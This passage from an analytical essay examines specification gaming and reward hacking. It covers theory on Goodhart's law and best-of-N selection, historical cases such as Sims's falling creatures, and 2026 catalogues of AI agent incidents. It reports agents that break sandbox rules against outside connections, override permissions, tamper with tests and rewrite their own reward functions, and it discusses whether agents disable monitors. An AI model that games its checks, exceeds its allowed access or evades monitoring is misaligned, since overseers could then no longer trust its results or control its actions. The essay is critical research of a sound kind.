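The outcome is worse if the noise is greatest for the worst candidates. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that selection can then do worse than random choice, even with normally distributed errors.

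A simple case is a system that writes many answers to a question and submits the one its reward model likes best. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, suppose that right answers score higher on average but that the scores of wrong answers vary more. With a few answers to choose from, the higher average decides. With many, the highest score tends to come from the group that varies more, and the system picks a wrong answer. If μ stands for a group's average score and σ for its standard deviation, with c for correct and w for wrong, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

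n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The crossover comes at about 7 answers if the averages differ by 1, and at about 3,000 if they differ by 2. Accuracy begins to fall before the crossover, so the formula gives a rough scale rather than a safe limit. It still shows that a modest improvement in a reward model can greatly delay the decline without preventing it.

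*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the real goal and strong when it is harmful. By that definition, the catastrophe described by Kwa and colleagues is a weak case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a strong case, in which large errors accompany low true value and selection drives true value to its minimum. It also shows that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with optimization even when the two are correlated.

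Their formula for the normal case also implies that if high error is strongly enough correlated with low value, the true value falls as the score rises. But then the score and the goal already move in opposite directions among ordinary candidates, and a designer could notice this in a small sample. The foresight argument needs a less visible failure, in which the score works well for ordinary candidates and badly for the top few.

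Gui and colleagues show how hard such a flaw can be to detect. If it affects only the top fraction δ of scores, it can change the average result of picking the best of N candidates by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range of outcomes. This is the search formula with δ in place of p. With 100 candidates, a flaw in the top ten-thousandth of scores can change the result by at most about 1 percent of the range, and it can have its full effect only when N is well above 10,000. Gui and colleagues advise against assuming that a curve will keep rising because it has risen so far.

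They also looked for such flaws in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six were on the same programming task. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two programs, and about 6 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Three others did worse than random selection whenever they chose among several programs. These failures are real but uncommon, and they appeared in small searches, where a designer could have caught them. The data had only 32 answers per question, too few to reveal the rarer kind of flaw that the argument is mostly about.

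### What Skalse and colleagues proved

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a designer can choose a score that never leads the wrong way. It compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward that the designer actually uses, across a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The pair is hackable if the proxy ranks any two policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

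Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as cleaning a room is all or nothing. It ignores the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth no more than the room the robot would give up to clean it.

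The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and cleans only the attic if it lands heads, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the coin policy a higher score, half a room on average compared with zero for the kitchen policy. The true reward is higher for the kitchen policy, which gets credit for a whole room.

This is an instance of their main theorem. Suppose the set of policies includes every small variation in probability around some policy, and the proxy and the true reward each prefer some policies to others. Then the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not remove this requirement. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action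 in each state. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

With a finite set of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies' patterns of behaviour do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that condition, which the original result lacked. It also considers simulators like those of Punch and Feldt, where the reward may be right but the physics wrong. On large sets of policies, a simulator whose ranking differs from the real ranking will again reverse the order of some pair. On finite sets, a useful simulator that avoids such reversals is not guaranteed to exist. However, if designers can tolerate small reversals, a planner that does not look too far ahead can stay safe.

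The theorem supports the foresight view less than it may seem to. It contains no measure of the optimizer's strength, so it can't show that stronger optimizers do worse. It also counts reversals that would never matter. For example, a robot that fully optimizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans two of the three rooms, which is better than either policy in the reversed pair. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

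*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that scores best on the proxy is worse than some reference policy. A repaired proxy can be provably safe in that sense. Skalse and colleagues do establish that a designer who wants a guarantee against every reversal must restrict the policies, limit the optimization or get the reward exactly right.

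### Testing the argument

The search formula gives zero when p is zero, however large N is. Some specifications have no flaw, as the full definition of sorting shows, and others have none that any optimizer could reach. Someone who holds the foresight view can reply that the test involved more than the definition of sorting. GenProg once got full marks by deleting the files that held the correct answers, which didn't depend on what sorting means. That reply is fair for a program with access to the files, but removing that access is an ordinary repair.

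The intended solution may also be easier to find than the exploit. Suppose that one trial in 100 solves the task as intended, one in 10,000 triggers the flaw, and the search stops as soon as either happens. The search finds the flaw first only about 1 percent of the time, and allowing the optimizer more trials hardly changes this figure. If the task is so hard that only one trial in a million solves it as intended, the search finds the flaw first about 99 percent of the time. The result depends on the ratio of the two chances. Krakovna and colleagues call stacking the Lego block a relatively difficult manoeuvre, and flipping it was the easy way to get the reward.

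A stronger optimizer is more likely to find the intended solution but also more likely to find a loophole, so strength alone does not determine which it will use. A model that can solve the task has less need of a loophole. But this protection disappears if the search continues after the first success and the exploit scores higher, as it did in CoastRunners, where circling earned more points than any normal race. The protection also weakens if people keep giving stronger optimizers harder tasks.

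More capable models may also better understand what people want. The AI in Yudkowsky's heroin story treats each penalty as a literal boundary, while a person would take the first one as a hint about all the rest. The post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses this contrast, and a reply to it says that people who patch chatbots know the system well enough to write a "semi-general patch". In a comment on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a system to maximize a goal minus a list of forbidden methods, because such a design "looks totally doomed".

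Bostrom's answer to the point about understanding is that his AI may know its programmers did not mean paralysed faces, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant. Whether this applies to a real model depends on its training. If developers reward a model for passing tests, understanding the tester's intentions better could help it carry them out, or predict which shortcuts the tester will miss. Christiano's prediction is also only partly comforting. Krcah and Charles Ofria were competent researchers, and both patched a score or a rule against the behaviour they had just seen. But they were working with small simulations, and Christiano was talking about sophisticated AI.

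The sceptics' strongest reply is that designers can search too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which uses small tests to estimate how often a model will misbehave across a much larger number of queries, suggests using optimization to find rare behaviours during evaluation. Designers can likewise run a strong optimizer against a specification to find its flaws before relying on it.

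Suppose the designer runs M trials in rehearsal and repairs every flaw that appears, and the optimizer then runs N trials of the same kind in real use. If a flaw has probability p of appearing in each trial, it does harm only if it stays hidden in rehearsal and appears in use, which has probability (1 − p)^M × [1 − (1 − p)^N]. When M equals N, this probability is at most 25 percent, whatever p is. The maximum is about 4 percent with nine times as many trials in rehearsal as in use, and about 72 percent with a tenth as many. These figures are for a single flaw. With ten independent flaws, each at the 25 percent maximum, the chance that at least one does harm is 94 percent.

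This calculation does not depend on whether the designer foresaw the particular flaw. If a thorough rehearsal was practical and nobody ran it, the designer-error reading is stronger. But the calculation assumes that the rehearsal uses the same kind of search as the real run, and a designer who rehearses with last year's model may miss flaws that this year's model can find. The rehearsal also needs a visible sign that something is wrong and a setting where it does no harm, both of which Ofria had.

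## What it would mean to call an optimizer creative

The mathematician Ada Lovelace anticipated Arthur Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reproduces, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

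If that holds for every computer, an unintended solution can only be a mistake by whoever gave the orders. People who take the third reading disagree. They use "error" for a mismatch between the specification and what the designer wanted, and "creative" for a result that is new and meets some standard of value. An unintended solution can then be both an error and creative, though whether it counts as creative depends on the definition.

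Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" fits these cases badly, because a designer who uses an evolutionary algorithm usually knows how to order a search and score the results but not how to build what she wants. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) grants that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but adds that if programmers could tell it explicitly what to do, "there'd be no bugs".

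### Turing's surprises

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered two versions of Lovelace's remark. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked in reply who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

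Turing's example is closer to ordinary carelessness than to invention. He assumes that the voltage at one point is the same as at another, forgets the assumption, and is then surprised by the experiment. He admitted that this invited lectures on his "vicious ways", but he saw no reason to doubt the surprise. So in his answer to Lovelace, Turing already treats a person's error and a machine's surprising result as compatible.

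Turing expected a critic to say that his surprise at a machine came from a creative mental act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book. That is true, but it shows only that the observer does the same work in each case. Surprise alone doesn't show that its source is creative, since a cloud shaped like a face can surprise someone too.

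Turing's next remark is more useful. He thought that people deny machines can surprise us because they assume that a mind which learns a fact learns all its consequences at once, and so they see no merit in working consequences out. An unintended solution is a consequence that the designer had not worked out. The physicists' energy model implied from the start that carbon atoms placed at a single point would score well, and William Punch's search found this consequence.

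In *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*, Delacroix (2017) objects that Turing considered only trivial surprises. She argues that people expect some of their calculations to fail, and that such surprises come entirely from how the observer interprets the result. She contrasts them with "co-produced" surprises, which also come from somebody's effort to originate something. In her view, current machines have no more ambition to do this than Babbage's engine had.

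This is a good reply to anyone who treats surprise as proof of originality. Robert Feldt's surprise at his nearly perfect braking programs was evidence about his expectations and his simulator, but it did not show that the search was inventive. The reply doesn't settle the dispute about foresight, though, because a person can expect some calculation to fail without knowing which one. And it rules out machine originality only if originality requires an endeavour, which is also disputed.

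Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci criticize Turing more harshly in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they think computers surprise us only because we are not clever or careful enough, or because the hardware fails, and never because a computer has originated anything. The entry replies that people originate something in almost every conversation, by producing new sentences that suit the occasion. Language models now do this routinely, so if that standard is right, machines often originate things.

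### Karl Sims's falling creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks. Simple neural networks drove their joints. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored each creature on land by its average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or snakelike movement. Instead, the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

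A rough calculation shows why the score favoured height. When a uniform tower of height h topples without its foot slipping, its centre moves h/2 horizontally. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of h/20, so a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. The search could therefore improve the score by making bodies a little taller each time, whereas a clumsy first attempt at walking might score almost nothing.

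Sims stopped the falling by letting each body settle before measuring its speed. The search then produced creatures that crawled, hopped and pulled themselves along.

Falling was original by Lehman and colleagues' standard definition, in that Sims had not suggested it. It was also effective at covering ground, and it would work outside the simulator, unlike the heap of carbon atoms, since real towers fall too. But like the atoms, the creatures meet the definition only if "effective" means scoring well rather than serving the designer's purpose.

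The definition is easier to apply to natural evolution, which Lehman and colleagues discuss first. An adaptation is effective if it helps an organism survive and reproduce, and no designer wanted a different result. They also compare digital evolution to lawyers, whom people often call creative for finding subtle loopholes. But a lawyer's loophole serves a client while defeating the purpose of whoever wrote the law, whereas Sims wrote the rule and was also the only person the result could have served.

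Boden calls an idea P-creative, or psychologically creative, if it is valuable and new to the person who had it, and H-creative, or historically creative, if nobody has had it before. The distinction applies loosely to an evolutionary algorithm, which is not a person with ideas, if we treat the whole search as the creator. Sims started from random bodies rather than his own designs, so falling was new to the search. Falling is hardly new in history, although Sims's creatures may have been the first to use it to get a high score for walking. When Peter Krcah's jumping creatures later toppled over, the trick was new to his search but not to the field.

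Both kinds of creativity also require value, which again raises the question of whose standard to use. Boden says that calling something creative is never purely a scientific matter, because it involves a social judgement of what is valuable. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she recommends asking how creative an idea is, and in which way, rather than whether it is creative. Some ideas combine familiar things, some explore an accepted style of thinking, and some transform that style. She compares exploration to turning off a motorway and finding a village that was already on the map.

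Sims's search for creatures was exploratory in this sense. Falling was a possible solution as soon as he chose blocks, gravity and a score for speed, and the search changed none of those rules. Boden doesn't consider exploration a lesser form of creativity, since most professional artists and scientists do little else.

Boden's evidence that transformation can happen in a machine comes from the University of Sussex, where researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design oscillators in real hardware. They ended up with a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. The circuit's behaviour also depended on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. Boden calls such factors unforeseeable as well as unforeseen. That is convincing for the soldering iron, but an engineer could have foreseen the general possibility that a circuit might pick up stray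 signals.

### Tests of explanation and intent

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a test that would not reward programs built to trick a judge. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) lists three conditions for their Lovelace Test. The machine must produce an output, and it must do so through a process it can repeat, not a hardware fluke. Its designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, must also be unable to explain how the machine produced the output.

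Sims's creatures meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because Sims could explain their behavior. A falling body turns height into movement, and he understood this well enough to stop it. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks accepts that programs often give results nobody anticipated, but says what matters is whether the programmer can explain them afterward. Surprise therefore doesn't count toward creativity on this test, and hindsight bias may make the fall look as easy to predict as it is to explain.

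Almost any unintended solution that a designer has understood and repaired will fail for the same reason. Riedl reports a stronger criticism, that no machine can pass, because anyone able to build it could explain its output given enough time. With a realistic time limit, some machines might pass, but they could do so merely by being hard to understand. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn to predict its answers from the ones it had already given. The answers were unpredictable only to people who had not seen how the program worked, which is a poor reason to call it creative.

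Riedl's own version drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator asks for a certain type of thing, adds any requirements she likes, and decides whether the result meets them. An evaluator who asked for a walking creature would presumably reject one that fell over, even if she never thought to forbid falling. But human evaluators can be fooled too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that people watching thought it was grasping the object.

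A definition that requires intent gives the clearest result. Sims's creatures didn't aim to score well or know that he wanted them to walk, so they don't qualify as creative. The creatures that later crawled and hopped don't qualify either, because the same blind process produced them. People who make discoveries by accident usually get credit because they recognize what the accident is good for, but here it was Sims who recognized what had happened.

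### Move 37 and the Lego block

Krakovna and colleagues place solutions on a spectrum according to how correct the specification was. AlphaGo's Move 37 and the flipped Lego block lie at opposite ends.

AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, and the rules determine who has won, so they could welcome any strange move that helped it win. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller specification would add two requirements to the one about height: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Flipping the block would then no longer satisfy the specification.

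Many specifications are partly right, so it makes sense to speak of a spectrum. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that was twice as good as the designs an earlier method had identified as probably the best. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Even winning a game can be the wrong measure. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by immediately making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their record of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Like Move 37, the move was unexpected and helped to win a board game, but it worked by exhausting the other programs' memory.

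The spectrum sorts solutions by whether anyone wanted them, not by how inventive they are. Flipping the block was easier than stacking it. Move 37 came from a program that could outplay a champion, and it led experts to reconsider their understanding of the game. An exploit could be as hard to find as Move 37 and still be unwanted. So Krakovna and colleagues are right that the same ability can produce both wanted and unwanted solutions, but it doesn't follow that flipping the block was as great an achievement as Move 37.

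### When an agent writes down the rule

Language-model agents, including those in the 2026 sandbox incidents, can write out reasoning before they act. Suppose one writes that its instructions forbid contact with outside computers, that the task looks impossible without it, and that it will connect anyway. Sims had no rule against falling, and his creatures could not have read one, but this agent's specification included the rule in words it could process.

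This changes what the designer's error could have been. She had thought of at least this kind of route, because she forbade it. Her mistake might have been leaving the connection open, or training the model in a way that rewarded finishing tasks more than obedience. The case is also weaker evidence that she lacked foresight, although she may not have expected the model to repeat her rule and then break it.

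It is harder to say whether the agent intended to break the rule. Its written reasoning is also an output shaped by training, and may not describe what produced the action. An investigator could run the task many times with and without the rule. If the agent takes the forbidden route equally often and in the same way, the rule probably had little effect on its behavior. If it takes the route less often when the rule is present, or starts to conceal it, then the optimizer has some notion of what the designer wanted.

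Intent alone would not make the action creative. A student who admits in writing that she is cheating, and then copies her neighbour's answers, has done nothing original. When Boden says that transformation breaks accepted rules, she means rules that define a way of thinking. Her example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who dropped the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms and proposed a ring for benzene. An instruction to stay off the internet limits what an agent may do, and the agent can break it with a method hackers have used for decades.

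### Whether the word matters for risk

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he replaced it with a test. Boden likewise says that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer. We can judge how dangerous an optimizer is without answering it. The danger depends on how likely the search is to reach a flaw, what damage the flaw allows, and how soon somebody notices. Sims's creatures were creative by one definition and harmed nobody. An agent with no originality could still do great damage by repeating a published attack.

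Some of the properties in the definitions do affect risk, however. If an exploit is new to the optimizer but already known to people, a designer can look it up. Krcah, who was building on Sims's work, had a precedent for creatures that topple instead of doing what the designer wanted. An exploit that is new in history won't be on any list of past cases, so the designer needs rehearsals, further barriers and monitoring. Explanation matters for repair, because a designer who can't tell how a system produced a result can't be confident that a patch has removed the cause.

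An agent that understands the rules may also find a way around them faster. Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to evade his tests through repeated mutation and selection, without understanding anything. An agent that can read a description of the test might evade it on the first attempt.

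## How the cases were collected and what they can show

William Punch's carbon atoms, Karl Sims's falling creatures and Charles Ofria's organisms all appear in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The organizers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, the study of evolution inside computers, and picked 32 of the 90 submissions as "greatest hits". Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The stories are therefore signed, firsthand accounts, but the contributors also had a reason to send in a good story.

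Many of the 32 stories are about results that were better than the researchers had hoped or that resembled something in nature, rather than about flaws. In one, pictures from an evolutionary algorithm won an award at a University of Wyoming student art show, a result that did not depend on an overlooked bug.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps the other main collection, a public spreadsheet to which anyone can submit a case. She accepts only behaviours that are clearly hacks, to exclude solutions that are merely poor or surprising. The list began in April 2018 with about 30 examples, many from earlier lists, and Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 in April 2020. A copy called *Specification Gaming Examples*, whose newest source dates from 2021, has 62 examples. What appears to be a later copy, reformatted under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, with sources up to 2023.

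About 44 of the 62 entries rely on a paper. The rest rely on sources such as blog posts, videos, press articles, a talk, a tweet and a Hacker News comment. A paper is not always the better source. The CoastRunners entry cites a blog post in which OpenAI describes its own experiment, while an entry about a soccer robot that vibrated against the ball cites a 1999 paper that relays other researchers' experience.

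The two collections also overlap. Fourteen of the 62 entries came from Lehman and colleagues, so anyone who cites both collections as separate evidence counts those cases twice. Entries don't match projects one to one, either. Sims's 1994 paper supplies three entries, while four exploits from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment share a single entry.

The rule about clear hacks leaves room for judgement. One entry, about a program that made a key reappear in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, has a note that this may be an intended feature of the game. Another is about an evolved circuit that needed a logic gate with no connection to the rest of it. That is very odd, but it is hard to say which of the designer's aims it defeated.

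### Why a list gives no rate

The number of stories in a collection depends on how many projects there were, what share produced an unintended solution, and what share of those solutions people reported. If people reported every case, a hundred stories could come from 1,000 projects with a 10 percent rate or from 10,000 projects with a 1 percent rate. If they reported only one case in ten, a hundred stories could come from 10,000 projects with a 10 percent rate. Neither collection includes a count of projects or of unreported cases, so the number of stories gives only a minimum for the number of unintended solutions.

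Lehman and colleagues conclude from the "diversity and abundance" of their examples that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception", but ninety submissions cannot show how common it is. Their own experience is better evidence, since they say that every seasoned researcher in the field knows about such surprises. This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from people who have watched a great many runs, though people remember surprises better than uneventful runs. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised. The survey would be more useful if it asked each researcher about their latest project, whether or not anything odd had happened, so that the answers included uneventful projects.

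The list compiled by Krakovna and colleagues shows how varied loopholes are. They write that it "demonstrates the magnitude of the problem", but its sixty loopholes are spread over dozens of projects and almost forty years, so each designer may have had only one or two to fix. A designer who faced sixty in a single project would be in a much worse position, and the list can't show how often that happens.

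Some cases go unreported because researchers fix the bug and move on. Lehman and colleagues also point out that journals expect authors to report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Other researchers don't realize they have found anything. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, noticed that some simulated organisms kept genes for cooperation, despite the harm to their own fitness, because those genes overlapped with essential ones. He took this for an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature.

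Striking cases spread easily. A video of a burning boat going round in circles is more likely to be shared than a report of a score that is 3 percent too high because of a rounding error. This affects what kinds of cases people hear about, as well as how many. The record probably contains too many bizarre results that nobody would have predicted and too few routine faults that engineers expect, which makes engineers' foresight look worse than it is.

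A different bias favours the sceptics, who say that every case contains an identifiable flaw. A researcher usually has to find the flaw before reporting a case, so flaws that produced believable wrong answers and that nobody noticed are missing. In one case reported without a known flaw, an evolved player of the video game Q*bert gained close to a million points after the platforms began to blink, and the researchers wrote that this happened "for a reason unknown to us".

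The size of a list can't show a trend either. Krakovna's list doubled between 2018 and 2020, then grew by only about nine entries over the next three years or so, while AI models improved greatly. The slower growth doesn't mean that specification gaming almost stopped in 2020. About half of the 62 entries have sources dated 2017 to 2019, around the list's launch, when reinforcement learning was popular and people were looking for examples to submit.

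### Newer records of AI agents

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has collected cases more carefully. It published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026, after a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), contains 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each one for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task.

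Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating and, after a quick review, kept the ones it found most interesting. Two more incidents come from companies that wished to remain anonymous. METR found the remaining 24 by having an AI agent search public documents, and included every incident described in enough detail.

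Of those 24 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes about new models, and 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. These counts could simply reflect how much each document disclosed, since a company that describes its incidents in detail will look worse in a catalogue like this than one that discloses little. They therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. For the same reason, they don't show a steep rise in misbehaviour between Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is involved in only 1 incident, and its Mythos Preview, which is involved in 13.

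METR also reports that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But an agent that had covered its tracks well would probably not be in the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

METR's catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and METR believes that most of the 24 public incidents happened during real use. The incidents are therefore good evidence, and better evidence than many laboratory demonstrations, that agents sometimes misbehave when no researcher is trying to make them do so.

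METR could also calculate a rate from its own tests by dividing the number of cheating solutions by the number of attempts. Outsiders would need much more access to do the same for incidents inside companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Those researchers could rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred. Both steps would show how many times the behaviour did not happen, which a catalogue of incidents leaves out.

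*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a much larger and less selective collection. The site gathers public complaints about AI agents from places where programmers talk, such as Hacker News and GitHub, and uses a language model to sort them into fourteen categories of misbehaviour. The published set has 3,607 incidents, which the site describes as "Reports, not verified events".

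Most of the reports describe little harm, with 41 percent rated negligible, 38 percent minor and 3.4 percent severe. Only 217 reports, or 6 percent, are labeled "reward hacking". Two other labels, for faking a measurement and for tampering with tests, also describe specification gaming, and including them brings the share to at most 10 percent.

An accompanying essay with the same title (2026) nevertheless calls the whole collection "over three thousand examples of reward hacking in the wild". It uses a broader definition that includes "over-eagerness", as when an agent overrides a permission to finish its task. The essay argues that training rewarded models more for finishing tasks than for respecting limits. That may be true of the models in general, but a user's complaint that an agent deleted some files can't show that the deletion was reward hacking, because the user can't know what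 training rewarded.

Automatic sorting also has a base-rate problem. Suppose 1 post in 100 describes a real incident, and a language model catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other posts. About half of the flagged posts would then be mistakes, even though the model classified 99 percent of all posts correctly. The site includes only reports with a confidence of at least 0.9, which should help if the confidence figures are accurate.

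A rise in reports over time would not show that agents were getting worse. If people gave agents ten times as many tasks and misbehaviour per task fell by half, the number of incidents would still rise fivefold. The site charts the share of each month's reports at each severity level, which avoids part of this problem. Those shares could still shift if people began trusting agents with more valuable files.

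### Objections to the evidence

Some researchers think the study of AI misbehaviour relies too heavily on anecdotes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this criticism of research into whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory to test, and that research on scheming risks making the same mistakes.

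A famous story from ape research shows the difficulty. The chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", and her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it. Critics replied that she could have been signing about the water and then about the bird. To decide between these explanations, we would want to know how often Washoe produced pairs of signs that made no sense, and the swan story doesn't include that information.

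This criticism applies only weakly to the carbon atoms case. Punch's team could see where the atoms were and what energy the model had assigned to them, so they could explain the result without guessing at a motive. The criticism applies more strongly to METR's catalogue, because METR describes the agents as acting "deliberately" and scores how far they "knowingly" overreached. A log can show that an agent used a forbidden password, but whether it did so knowingly is an interpretation, even when the agent has written out its reasoning.

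It makes sense to investigate a single dangerous act and fix whatever allowed it, even if nobody can say how common such acts are or what caused this one. But a single act does not justify a claim about what AI models tend to do.

Experiments can avoid some weaknesses of anecdotes, but they have others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties, including reward hacking, that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

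The reviewers rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The rating rests on only two studies. Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and the models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1 percent of the time, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. Bondarenko and colleagues found specification gaming in models trained to reason at length, though the reviewers had doubts about the prompts and how little they varied.

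The label "weakly plausible" rests on so few studies that, under the review's rules, two equally good studies with opposite findings would lower it to "speculative". The reviewers may well have missed such studies, because they chose partly by influence. Uuk and colleagues admit that this probably favoured striking positive findings. They reply that the bias works against their conclusion, since even a selection that favoured positive findings gave only weak support. This is a fair defence against the charge that they were too sceptical, but "weakly plausible" may still be too generous.

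The scoring also relies heavily on judgement. For situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), a strict reading of the scores gives "highly implausible", while a generous one could give "weakly plausible". The reviewers also had AI models suggest problems with each study and did not strictly keep the scorers from seeing these suggestions, so the three ratings were not fully independent.

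Uuk and colleagues give two reasons not to treat weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety. First, their review covers models released up to mid-2025, and more capable models have since replaced them. Second, a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might be too risky for a responsible researcher to run, so the evidence might stay weak even if the danger were real. This second reason matters less for reward hacking, because a model that cheats on a coding test usually harms nobody and researchers can observe it as often as they like.

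According to the review, the experiments already show that models can hack rewards, and the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions. METR's incidents help answer this because, unlike the two experiments, they include cheating that no experimenter had tried to provoke, though they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. In a test that compared output with stored correct answers, GenProg got full marks by deleting the answer files. This refutes the assumption that a program can pass such a test only by producing the correct answers, and would do so even if it happened only once in a million runs.

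A case can also show how a failure works if somebody traced it, as Robert Feldt did with his landing simulator. Other engineers can then check their own simulators for the same fault, even if they don't know how common it is. Both uses depend on accurate details, and some of these stories have changed in the retelling.

Single cases can't establish the designer-error or failing-foresight readings, because both depend on how often things happen. To show that these are ordinary mistakes, a sceptic has to argue that careful engineers would have caught most of them. Showing that foresight fails more often as optimizers get stronger requires comparing failure rates, ideally by giving weaker and stronger systems the same tasks and counting every run. The collections contain neither the proportion nor the rates. They support the third reading most directly, partly because it doesn't depend on frequency.

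## How some stories changed in the retelling

### The tank classifier

A widely told story concerns the US Army and a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. Researchers showed the network photographs of woods with and without hidden tanks until it could tell them apart, and it also did well on photographs they had held back. But it did no better than chance on a fresh set. Somebody then noticed a flaw in the labelled photographs that served as the specification. One group had been taken on sunny days and the other on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

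Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected more than twenty versions of the story of a neural network trained to spot tanks, and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions are set anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War of 1991. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the network picks up on clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI research, put the tanks in sunshine, while Eliezer Yudkowsky put them under cloud. By 2002 a lecture at Rice University had unmanned tanks firing wildly on hazy days. These contradictions don't prove that someone made the story up, because people garble real events too. A stronger reason for doubt is that no version leads back to a report of the failure or to anyone who saw it.

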